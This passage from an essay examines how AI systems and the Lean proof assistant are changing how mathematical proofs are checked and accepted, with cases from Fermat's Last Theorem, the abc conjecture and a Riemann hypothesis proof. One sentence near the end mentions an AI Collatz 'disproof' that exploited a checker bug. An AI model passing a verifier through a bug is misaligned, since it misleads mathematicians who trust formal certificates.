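has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but N might not exist.

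Two simpler polynomials show both possibilities. If p is 2x₁ − n, there is a solution for n = 0 but none for n = 1, so N = 1 and r = 1/2. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist and the author's remark doesn't refer to any number. Lean can still accept a translation of the remark, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

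Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether N exists. They use a well-known theorem that for any program, there is a polynomial equation in at most nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops. With a suitable p, N exists exactly when a given program runs forever on at least one input. Even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem would settle only one input at a time, and there are infinitely many inputs. The proof shows that no algorithm using such a device could decide every case.

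The paper then ranks problems by how many nested limits a solution needs. The halting problem needs one. A solver can run the program for longer and longer, answering "it never stops" unless the program stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, though nobody can be sure when it has become final. Deciding whether N exists takes two limits, and more elaborate definitions can take any finite number, so no finite number is enough for all of them. The paper therefore calls faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", where "computational problem" means only one that a finite number of limits can solve.

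The mathematics looks right, but it has little bearing on ordinary papers, because it concerns a translator that must answer correctly for every text in an infinite, specially constructed family. Similarly, nobody can write a program that decides, for every program, whether it stops, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Most authors also show that a number like N exists before they define it, and a referee would return the imaginary textbook and ask for the same.

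The theorem also leaves a translator some honest options. It can decline to translate when it cannot tell, as Bastounis and colleagues themselves say a trustworthy one sometimes must. Or it can write down what the author took for granted and mark it as unproved. If `B n` says that the equation has no solution for n, one line is enough:

```
theorem N_exists : ∃ n : ℕ, B n := sorry
```

The Lean file then has the same gap as the textbook. To write this line, the translator has to notice that the author assumed N exists, but doesn't have to find out whether it does, which is the hard part of the theorem.

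The proof also gives no error rate, since it would hold equally well if AI systems mistranslated half of all papers or one in a million. The paper's evidence from practice is more troubling, though it doesn't give a rate either. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books were formalized. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through these and found a fatal error in every one. That is one reader's verdict on one book, and it concerns statements more than proofs. The two Navier–Stokes examples are not a random sample. Somebody could get a proper estimate by drawing lemmas at random from papers that come with Lean code and comparing each with its formal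 version, but nobody seems to have done this. Firsching and colleagues did something similar with 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*.

### What a rejected author can claim

Suppose a referee rejects a manuscript, and the author returns with a Lean proof of the main theorem. If the referee had said that the theorem was false, the referee was wrong. If the referee had said that the proof of Lemma 3 doesn't work, the Lean proof may be irrelevant to the objection. A referee who rejected the written proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 would have been right, although the theorem is true and a machine can confirm it. If the Lean proof uses a different argument, it doesn't show that the written proof was correct, so the rejection may not have been a false rejection. The author does now have a correct proof to submit.

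To defend the original text, the author has to show that the formal proof follows it. Flyspeck linked the two by giving each lemma in Hales's book a random seven-letter code that also appears in the HOL Light scripts. OUIJTWY, for example, marks the fact that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to 90 degrees. A reader can look up the code and compare the two statements. Keeping the book and the scripts consistent as both changed took Hales considerable effort, and for a second version he would want software that generates the formal text from the written one.

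If every lemma in a manuscript matches a formal one, the written proof of a lemma may still contain a mistake, but the mistake can't invalidate later results that rely on the lemma, because the lemma is true anyway. However, somebody has to compare hundreds of statements instead of one. AI systems could compare them first, and a referee could then read closely only where the two versions differ. At Lemma 8.6, the authors could either defend the m + 4 in the paper or change it to m + 5 and make sure that the later pages still work.

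Heegner's case shows why the comparison matters. Alan Baker's solution confirmed Heegner's theorem, but it used a completely different method, so it was no evidence that Heegner's 1952 paper was sound. Somebody had to go back and read the paper to find that out.

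## Which correct arguments still fail to pass a proof assistant?

A correct argument may not lead to a formal proof. No argument will pass if the formal statement is accidentally false, but correct arguments for properly stated theorems also fail to pass. Most of the obstacles came up in August 2026, when Anthropic set its model Claude to formalize the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes passages from the model's reasoning that show how Claude overcame some of them.

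### Where arguments get stuck

Experts leave many steps of a proof unwritten. The proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor needs an obstruction to vanish, which takes extra care to show at the prime 5. Claude recalled that 5 was special, then worked out that a problem could arise only if a particular group of symmetries collapsed onto the four rotations of a square. In the doubtful case, the group consists of either all permutations of five objects or only the even ones. Neither group can collapse that way, because any collapse preserves at most whether a permutation is odd or even. A specialist can pass over this step quickly, but Lean accepts it only when somebody has written out every part.

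Reasoning from pictures causes a different kind of delay. One part of the Fermat proof concerns a curve that geometers picture as two lines glued together at several points. Claude got stuck on the usual way of making this precise and switched to algebra. If the point aᵢ on one line is glued to bᵢ on the other, a function on the whole curve is a pair of polynomials p and q with

p(aᵢ) = q(bᵢ) for every i.

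The proof needed line bundles, which are slightly more general objects. For these, the condition becomes p(aᵢ) = λᵢ q(bᵢ), where each λᵢ is a fixed non-zero number. Lean can work with pairs of polynomials. Hales had similarly replaced drawings of graphs with hypermaps. If an author has only a picture, somebody has to find an algebraic description of it before a proof assistant can check the argument.

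Concepts missing from the library add far more work. Xena's *FLT* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's code develops Fontaine theory, a tool for studying symmetries of equations at a single prime, and a good part of Barry Mazur's work on modular curves. The finished proof is about five times as long as Mathlib.

Sometimes an argument's foundations don't fit the proof assistant well. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University, whose disputed proof of the abc conjecture is discussed below, likes to define constructions by arbitrary formulas of set theory. Lean can express any particular formula directly, but to make a statement about all formulas, one must first define the language of set theory as an object inside Lean. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) recalls his surprise on learning that Mathlib had no such definition, though a researcher named Shogo Saito had written one. After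 talking to Lean experts, he decided that the first stages of his project could do without it. A mismatch of foundations usually seems to require only a workaround, because translations between set theory and type theory exist.

Finally, the code may be too large to run, as the Fermat proof was on Kevin Buzzard's own machine. According to Xena, he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so he had to borrow a bigger machine before giving a verdict. Few mathematicians have such a machine, but one person with access to one can publish the result for everyone else.

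### What a failed attempt tells us

Suppose you think a written proof has an 80% chance of being correct, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. A team tries to formalize it for six months and gives up. Suppose also that such attempts fail for 60% of correct proofs, because of the obstacles above, and for 90% of flawed ones. (Formalizers repair the other 10% along the way.) To update the odds, multiply them by the ratio of these two figures:

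4 × 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 2.7.

Odds of 2.7 to 1 are a probability of about 73%, so six months of failure have lowered your confidence by only seven percentage points. The next table starts from the same 80% each time. All the figures are illustrative.

| What happened | How often, if the proof is correct | How often, if it is flawed | Chance that it is correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team gave up | 60% | 90% | 73% |
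| The team gave up, using much better tools | 5% | 60% | 25% |
| Everything passed except one step, which experts could not explain | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Somebody found a counterexample to a lemma that the proof needs | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Failing to pass a proof assistant is weak evidence that a proof is wrong as long as correct proofs often fail too. Better tools make each failure stronger evidence because they let more correct proofs pass, even though they also repair more of the flawed ones. Failure at a single step is also stronger evidence of a gap in the argument than general failure, because most innocent explanations, such as a missing library or a lack of memory, would normally cause trouble in many places.

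The Fermat run produced small examples of most of this. On its third day, Claude was relying on the claim that certain power series have bounded denominators, meaning that one fixed number clears all the fractions. Another agent objected. A simplified version of the counterexample is

q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …

for a prime p, where the denominators grow forever. Claude dropped the route and noted that the statement it had been trying to prove might still be true. The counterexample destroyed one argument and left the statement where it was.

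Later that day Claude found a counterexample to a general statement about maps between spaces. The counterexample worked on an ordinary line, which has functions such as u, but it would fail on a connected space that is closed up at infinity, where the only functions are constants. A lemma that is false as written can therefore become true with one more condition. The zero in the table applies to the proof as written, and the author may have repaired it by the next morning.

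Running out of time is poor evidence against an argument, partly because it is hard to predict how long a formalization will take. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. A team with only three days left might have read the plan and stopped.

### From twenty work-years to eleven days

Flyspeck took about twenty work-years to produce half a million lines. Hales lists what AI systems have since done with other theorems:

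| Date | What the AI system formalized | Output | Time or human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The prime number theorem (the company Math Inc.) | A proof in Lean | People stepped in whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook (Josef Urban) | 130,000 lines | Two weeks |
| March 2026 | The densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math Inc.) | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 | Announced about a week after the 8-dimensional case |
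| August 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million lines | Eleven days |

Line counts are a crude measure, since machines write long-winded code, and Urban used a set-theoretic proof assistant instead of Lean. Still, the change within twelve months is clear.

In the Fermat run, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. A team of Claude agents divided the proof into statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They had about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day. The finished proof, completed in eleven days, has 29,511 theorems and some 533,000 supporting lemmas. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it includes 106 files adapted from earlier projects, mostly written by people. Buzzard had been formalizing a more modern proof of the same theorem for some time, and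 he congratulated Anthropic on finishing first.

The agents that wrote the Lean proof saved effort by proving the big theorems only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare parts of the code with the original papers. He found that some intermediate results cover only the special curves that a counterexample to Fermat would produce, and that others use different definitions. None of the differences he looked into was a mathematical error in either the code or the papers. Somebody who wants to use Mazur's theorem for another purpose may need to formalize more cases.

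One person can now manage the work of formalizing an ordinary research paper. Taylor took a Lean course in Zurich in the autumn of 2025 and thinks he was probably its worst student. He estimates that he spent about ten hours in class, which was enough for him to check later that an AI model had stated his results correctly. In February 2026 a colleague suggested formalizing their joint papers, and within a month two were in Lean. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have since done the same. Taylor says that in February the job was far from trivial and the code was extremely poor, but that both have improved dramatically.

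He also uses formal proofs during his research. A paper of over a hundred pages on differential equations might have five or six largely separate parts, and an error in one can ruin the whole paper. Once Lean has checked a part, he can take more risks with the next. An author who works this way finds gaps long before a referee could.

### Who still cannot afford it?

To follow Taylor's instructions, an author needs a subscription to a frontier AI model, enough Lean to read a statement, and a field where the basic definitions exist or somebody will write them. Taylor's colleagues supplied much of this. One taught the course, and another built a library for the group's subject, Banach lattices. The library's core took about two months. A retired teacher with a correct proof in a neglected subject has none of these things, and Heegner would have been in much the same position. Referees are also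 least inclined to read this sort of author.

Nearly everyone still lacks the means to formalize a very large proof. Anthropic used an internal model on the Fermat proof, so in August an outsider could not have repeated the run at any price. In September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raised open access to research tools as one of the issues that OpenAI's result presents. Free access would help with the expense, but not with the shortage of people who understand an unusual theory well enough to state it correctly. Mochizuki's theory is still not in Lean, even though he has had a research group, an institute and several Lean experts available to him.

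### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. For 8 + 9 = 17, the primes are 2, 3 and 17, and their product is 102. There are exceptions, such as 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. The conjecture is that, for any exponent above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

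In August 2012, Mochizuki released four papers in which he claims to prove this using what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). A journal of his own institute in Kyoto published them in March 2021. Fesenko defends that choice in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, arguing that 90% of the world's experts in anabelian geometry, the field behind the theory, are based in Japan, and that specially appointed editors made the decision. Most mathematicians elsewhere did not change their minds.

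Mochizuki's progress report includes a simplified picture of the method. Take two copies of the whole numbers and link each x in one copy to its power xᴺ in the other. The link respects multiplication but not addition: for N = 2, (1 + 1)² is 4, while 1² + 1² is 2. If the logarithm of a number measures its size, the link multiplies sizes by N. IUT is supposed to show that a certain size h, its height, hardly changes all the same:

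N·h ≤ h + C,

where C is a small error. Subtracting h from both sides gives (N − 1)·h ≤ C, so h cannot be large, and a bound of this kind leads to the abc conjecture.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto in 2018 to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. They objected to the way it identifies various copies of the real number line with one another. The identifications do not fit together, because following them round a loop multiplies everything by a factor. Correcting for the factor makes the final inequality too weak. In the simplified picture, N reappears on the right:

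N·h ≤ N·h + C.

This holds for every h, so it gives no bound. Scholze later wrote that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work", as quoted by a commenter under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. Mochizuki replied that the two had simplified away the distinctions his argument depends on. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) still treats the objections as misunderstandings.

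Two teams have tried to formalize the disputed step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University in Japan leads one of them, Project LANA. Its core members include Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki who explained the theory to the others. The team worked in secret from the autumn of 2023 until 31 March 2026. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Topaz describes a point that the team reached repeatedly from different directions and could not get past. He could not say whether it was a gap in the proof or a limit of the team's understanding. Hoshi regretted that many members still felt there was an "insurmountable wall" there.

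According to the team's interim report of 17 July, the papers treat two calculations of a volume as "tautologically equivalent" without clearly explaining why (ZEN University, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, 2026). The team suspends judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture. It has not yet put the open points into a form that can go into Lean, so no kernel has checked the disputed step.

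The LANA team also disagrees with Scholze and Stix about what is wrong. Wolfgang Keller quotes the team's report at length in a comment on Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*. The team agrees that the identifications do not fit together and that forcing them to fit would ruin the inequality. But in the team's reading, Mochizuki's argument never uses them that way and depends on a different compatibility condition, which is "not manifestly false" and for which the team has no proof. Kiran Kedlaya, another core member, had already concluded that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication.

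Peter Woit, who has followed the dispute for years on his blog, finds this distinction unimportant. He says that Mochizuki asserts two things are the same, that nobody can give an argument for it, and that the problem is where Scholze and Stix located it eight years ago. He concludes that the journal published a proof with a gap, though he calls this a non-expert's opinion. Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Scholze and Stix are mistaken, that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, and that Joshi's own theory supplies what it lacks.

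Mochizuki's group is the second team. He considers the logic of the disputed step simple and wants to use Lean mainly for communication. He argues that mathematicians will not study a theory for years unless they are confident that it is right, and that they cannot gain that confidence without those years of study. A formal proof would give them the confidence first. In April 2026 the group was early in the first of his plan's five stages. It had written skeletal code for the end of the disputed step, from an intermediate statement he labels "3.11.5" to Corollary 3.12, but he did not think it was ready for release.

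How much could such a skeleton prove? The simplified inequality gives an idea:

```
example (N h C : ℝ) (key : N * h ≤ h + C) : (N - 1) * h ≤ C := by
  linarith
```

Lean accepts this because the `linarith` tactic handles simple inequalities, but the assumption `key` contains everything in dispute. Mochizuki's code is surely more elaborate, but it raises the same question of whether "3.11.5" already includes the compatibility that LANA cannot prove. If it does, the code moves the problem to an earlier stage. He seems to partly agree, since he writes that the first stage ultimately shows that the second, the proof of Theorem 3.11 itself, is the interesting one.

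LANA's experience belongs in the third row of the table of failures, not the first. Someone with inside knowledge of the theory spent more than a year explaining one step to willing experts, without success. This is strong evidence that the published papers do not contain a complete proof, weaker evidence that no repair exists, and no evidence about whether the conjecture is true. Mochizuki's proof is either the most prominent false rejection of the century so far or a false acceptance by the journal that published it.

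Another proof may soon settle the abc conjecture but leave the dispute over Mochizuki's papers unresolved. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved abc and a long list of related results. When Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) appeared the next day, he had released only the Lean statements, with `sorry` in place of every proof. He promised to release the proofs soon, and a kernel can then check them. Unless somebody finds the disputed step inside them, they would not show that Mochizuki's argument is correct, just as Baker's solution did not show that Heegner's was.

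### No Lean, no trust?

As formal proofs become easier to produce, readers may start to distrust any proof that lacks one. The policies that mathematical bodies adopted or proposed in 2026 mostly do not go that far. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for correctness, and asks professional bodies to maintain existing standards of scrutiny, as the London Mathematical Society (2026) summarizes it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals to require detailed disclosure. According to The Next Web, the Declaration's warning about plausible but unreliable arguments also applies to formal proofs, including those written in Lean, because somebody has to translate between the machine's version of a concept and the human one.

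The preprint server arXiv has gone further in punishing carelessness. It may suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist (CERN Courier, 2026). Afterwards they must get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. The reason, as quoted in The Aperiodical, is that "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is sensible for prose, but an invented reference cannot affect a theorem with a Lean proof, so the rule could shut out a correct and checkable result because of a fault in its bibliography.

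A strict requirement for Lean would cause many more false rejections. About 400 of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code. If 5% of those are fatally wrong, rejecting them all would stop about 20 wrong papers and 380 correct ones. Applying the same rule to older work would leave most of mathematics untrusted, since Mathlib's 300,000 theorems are only a small part of the literature. Hales mentions a project that aims to translate "all known math into formal code", but it started only in September.

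Requiring a formal proof makes more sense for some authors than for others. Nobody was going to read 400 machine-written papers closely, so many of the correct ones would have gone unjudged anyway, and a company that can generate them can usually afford to formalize them. A person who submits twenty readable pages is asking for a few days of a referee's time and may have no access to a frontier model. That person should be able to use a formal proof to overturn a rejection, but shouldn't need one to have the paper read.

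## Is a proof accepted if nobody understands it?

Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. Riemann himself thought it "very probable" in 1859, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's proof therefore changed few minds about whether the hypothesis is true. People can now use the hypothesis without adding "if the Riemann hypothesis holds", but they haven't yet learned from the proof why the hypothesis is true, or gained a method they can apply to other problems.

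### What acceptance has meant

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Take a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. It tries one small number after another, called bases, and any of them may expose n as composite. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, some base up to 2(ln n)² exposes every odd composite n. For a 100-digit number that means at most about 106,000 bases. If none of them exposes n, then n is prime. Until November this conclusion depended on an unproved hypothesis. Now it doesn't, and nobody who runs the test needs to know anything about Alpöge's argument. (Other tests already worked without the hypothesis, so the practical gain is small.)

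Mathematicians often need a proof's method, as well as its result, to solve new problems. Baker and Stark settled the class-number problem without Heegner's paper, but the paper also contained a way of constructing points on elliptic curves. Bryan Birch took up this method after returning to the paper, and "Heegner points" became a central tool in number theory. Number theorists had discounted the paper for about fifteen years, which delayed both the theorem and the method.

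When mathematicians say they accept a theorem, they usually mean that anyone may cite it without a warning. That requires good reason to believe the theorem, but very few who cite it understand the proof. Until recently, somebody had to understand it, at least piece by piece, because there was no other way to check it. Now people can check proofs they don't understand. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release and checking that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". He also quotes Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

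### Proof as a social process

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, the three computer scientists whom Pollack answered, argued against colleagues who hoped to prove computer programs correct. They started from the fact that written proofs leave out most of the logic. A complete deduction is supposed to exist in principle, but "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will" (quoted in Bernstein 2025, *Papers with computer-checked proofs*). They held that mathematicians instead trust a theorem because colleagues retell its proof in their own words, simplify it, and use the theorem in their own work, which brings out mistakes. They concluded that a machine's proof could never earn the same trust, because it is too long and dull for anyone to work through in this way.

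Their starting point is going out of date. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* dates the proof of the four-colour theorem to 1976 and its formal proof to 2005. The gap was sixteen years for the Kepler conjecture and three for the liquid theorem, and for the Riemann hypothesis the formal proof came first. Bernstein's own case studies support the view that it is often practical for authors to include machine-checked proofs in their papers.

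People do rework machine proofs too, at least when the theorem is famous. Luke Sernau and his colleagues used Claude to cut Alpöge's 175,187 files to 794. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short version passed all six kernels that come with Lean. In 1979 a colleague who checked a proof usually learned some of its ideas. This new social process lacks that learning, because somebody who compiles a file finds out only that it compiles.

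The old process also has too few people to check proofs. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the Erdős problems website already held dozens of AI-generated proofs in August. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and several submitters had said they weren't qualified to do so. If proofs could be accepted only through colleagues' attention, these would remain unaccepted until an expert vouched for them.

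### Proofs that nobody can survey

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko also wrote in 1979, about the four-colour theorem. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. We can know a theorem independently of experience if somebody can survey its proof, that is, take it in from beginning to end.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem.
3. We believe that part because computers are reliable, which we know from experience.
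4. Our knowledge of the four-colour theorem is therefore partly empirical.

Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem. He thought that mathematicians had changed what they meant by "proof" when they accepted it.

Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that we need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. That seems right, since a deduction is valid or invalid whether or not anyone can survey it. Tymoczko's first step also fits fewer human proofs than one might expect. A reader on page 280 of a long argument relies on her memory of page 20, and the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of journal pages written by about a hundred people. Nesterov calls the idea that mathematical proof is absolute, while science depends on trusting somebody's experiment, "merely a convenient lie".

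We can therefore accept Tymoczko's conclusion and still find it less alarming than it sounds. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) takes this view, arguing that earlier technology had already moved standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences, which accept well-designed experiments alongside theory. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", and that AI is changing this. If so, the new instrument is unusually easy to test. The empirical claim behind the Riemann certificate is only that certain programs ran correctly, and anyone with a large enough computer can run them again.

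### Theorems without understanding

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in a 1994 essay that mathematicians succeed when people come to think more clearly about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thought the unease about the four-colour theorem came from people's wish to understand it and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

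In the 1970s, William Thurston proved so much about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians stopped working on them. He came to think that his papers had recorded his results without conveying how he thought about them, and he took more trouble to teach people his later work.

Even if all of this is true, it gives no reason to withhold acceptance, because Thurston's argument is about what mathematicians should want from their work. A certificate can even help them gain the understanding he wanted. Someone who knows that a lemma is true can look for the reason without worrying that the lemma might be false, and Scholze learned why his own proof works while others were formalizing it.

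Tao's essay builds on Thurston's and describes five stages in the life of a proof. People find a proof, verify it, and explain it; other mathematicians digest and accept it; and it enters the textbooks in its best form, which is often not its first. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. A proof that nobody can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He also warned that a major theorem might soon have such a proof, and three months later one did.

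On the day of the Riemann release, Tao listed three new results from most to least "digested". The Euler blow-up came first, with a paper that people can read. Navier–Stokes came second, with a readable paper that needs more work, and the Riemann hypothesis came last, with only a Lean proof. All three have formal proofs, so the order doesn't reflect how likely the theorems are to be true.

Tao's rule for publication makes sense for journals, which have few referees and exist partly to spread ideas, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what people may cite. Under it, nobody could yet cite the Riemann hypothesis as proved, because Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the proof. Withholding acceptance for that reason would be a false rejection. "Incomplete" is also a slightly misleading word for Alpöge's proof, which lacks an explanation but has every step, unlike Hales's 1998 text,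 which was missing one.

### Is a Lean certificate an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he writes in his Proofs and Prompts essay that "this is also basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. The sceptic benefits from resisting. For example, someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will probably be convinced that two is the most. When Lean replaces the sceptic, nobody gets this benefit.

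The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a related argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that proofs are special because they give us reasons that don't rest on anybody's word, and that a proof must be intelligible and shareable to do this. They accept that mathematicians constantly rely on theorems from outside their own fields, but say that any of them could, in principle, go back and check the proofs.

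In practice, a mathematician can check the new proof for herself more easily than many old ones. To verify Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading it, she may need years of preparation. To verify the Riemann proof with con-leche, she needs a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory. She'll learn much less, but she won't have to take Alpöge's word for anything. Relying on these programs is more like using a set of scales than deferring to an authority, because people can rerun them, test them on invalid proofs, and replace them with programs of their own.

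Relying on human authority has also led to errors. Anyone who trusted the experts on Heegner's paper rejected a correct theorem. Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, found a serious mistake in one of his own papers years after it appeared, although other mathematicians had studied it closely. According to Tao's essay, the correctness of a formally verified proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". An unknown author has more to gain from formal verification than Alpöge did.

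Friedman is still right about his own case, because a certificate does not give him knowledge of a theorem if knowing it means having convinced himself of it. But most mathematicians don't know most of mathematics in this sense. De Toffoli and Duede require an argument to be intelligible to count as a proof. This has the stranger consequence that nobody could ever falsely reject an opaque proof, because an opaque argument would not be a proof.

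### Would understanding catch more errors?

People might also want to understand a proof to further check that the theorem is true. This would help, but less than they might expect if a kernel has accepted the proof and experts have reviewed the statement.

| Error | Kernel and reviewed statement | Somebody who understands the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A step that doesn't follow | Catch it | Usually catches it |
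| A fault that all the checkers share | Miss it | Would probably notice a step that makes no sense |
| A mistake in the statement that reviewers overlooked | Miss it | May notice that the proof is too easy or ignores a condition |
| A contradiction in the axioms | Miss it | Would almost certainly miss it too |

The overlooked mistake is the most practical case. Fermat's Last Theorem is false for n = 2, since 3² + 4² = 5², so a genuine proof has to use the condition n ≥ 3. If a reader finds that a proof doesn't use it, either a step is wrong or the statement doesn't mean what it seems to. The one-line proof of the version with an impossible condition fails this test because it never mentions n, but a kernel still accepts it, since kernels don't check whether a proof uses every condition.

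Number theorists have a similar test for proposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function with the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but with zeros off the critical line, including one near 0.81 + 85.7i. Any argument that used only the symmetry would also apply to this function, and so would prove something false. The function lacks the zeta function's direct link to the primes. Alpöge's argument passes the test, at least on the surface, because its main estimate concerns sums over powers of primes.

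Human readers also make mistakes, and these matter more as the checks improve. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert notices nine in ten real errors but also objects to one in a hundred correct proofs. If one paper in five is wrong, her objections are right about 96% of the time. But among proofs that have passed several kernels and a review of the statement, perhaps only one in 10,000 is wrong. In a million such proofs, she would catch 90 of the 100 wrong ones and object to about 10,000 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of her objections would be right. A community that required her approval would reject over a hundred correct proofs for each wrong one it stopped. It would do better to ask her which step she objects to and check that step in the Lean file.

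The record so far fits this. Aaronson wrote on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though he was presumably not counting the Collatz "disproof", which exploited a bug. The evidence is limited because few people have yet understood these proofs well enough to object.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, put a 164-page guide to the proof online on 21 November, the day after the release, and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. A second guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), is an illustrated web page that divides the argument into fourteen components and links them to the Lean code.

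The outline is easy to follow. We give each power of a prime p the weight log p, add up these weights in a suitable way for numbers up to x, and subtract the expected total. Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to what remains. If the zero's real part is β, the wave's height grows like x^β, so it grows like √x for a zero on the line and like x^0.6 for a zero with real part 0.6.

The proof first uses arithmetic to put a ceiling on certain combinations of these sums. For any small positive ε, they stay below

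x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout a window from some number Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows as far out as one likes. Analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the line would break through the ceiling. With a real part of 0.6, for example, one can take ε = 0.01. The ceiling is then x^0.59, and the wave outgrows it by a factor of x^0.01. This happens very slowly, as the factor reaches 10 only when x is 10^100, which is why the windows have to go on forever. Finally, non-trivial zeros come in pairs, ρ and 1 − ρ. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, so there can be none on the left either.

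People understand the last two steps well, and Lean has checked them separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. It is harder to explain why the ceiling holds. The argument uses chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For sums up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, or a thousand when x = 1,000,000. Rubinstein's guide works out the simplest case in full. For the general case, it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. The Lean code proves the theorem without these gaps, so a reader can study the guide knowing that the conclusion is true, but the guide doesn't yet explain why the ceiling holds in general.

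Alpöge first said the prose draft was 250,000 pages long, but he has since called that figure a joke and put the length closer to 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At twenty pages a day, one referee would then need about twelve years to read it instead of fifty. A shorter proof isn't always clearer, though. The edition of the Lean code that Sernau meant for readers has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as his compact edition.

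Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years because people move "only at biological speeds". He may be right about the field as a whole, but the first week suggests that a good exposition could come much sooner, and people can ask Alpöge questions. AI systems can already help write it, and *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* predicts that readers will one day replace "the proof is left to the reader" with a request to a language model. Tao's essay warns that such text can be too smooth. If every step reads equally easily, students can't tell which ones to work on. In a human paper, an apology or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, and Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by working through Bourgain's difficult papers.

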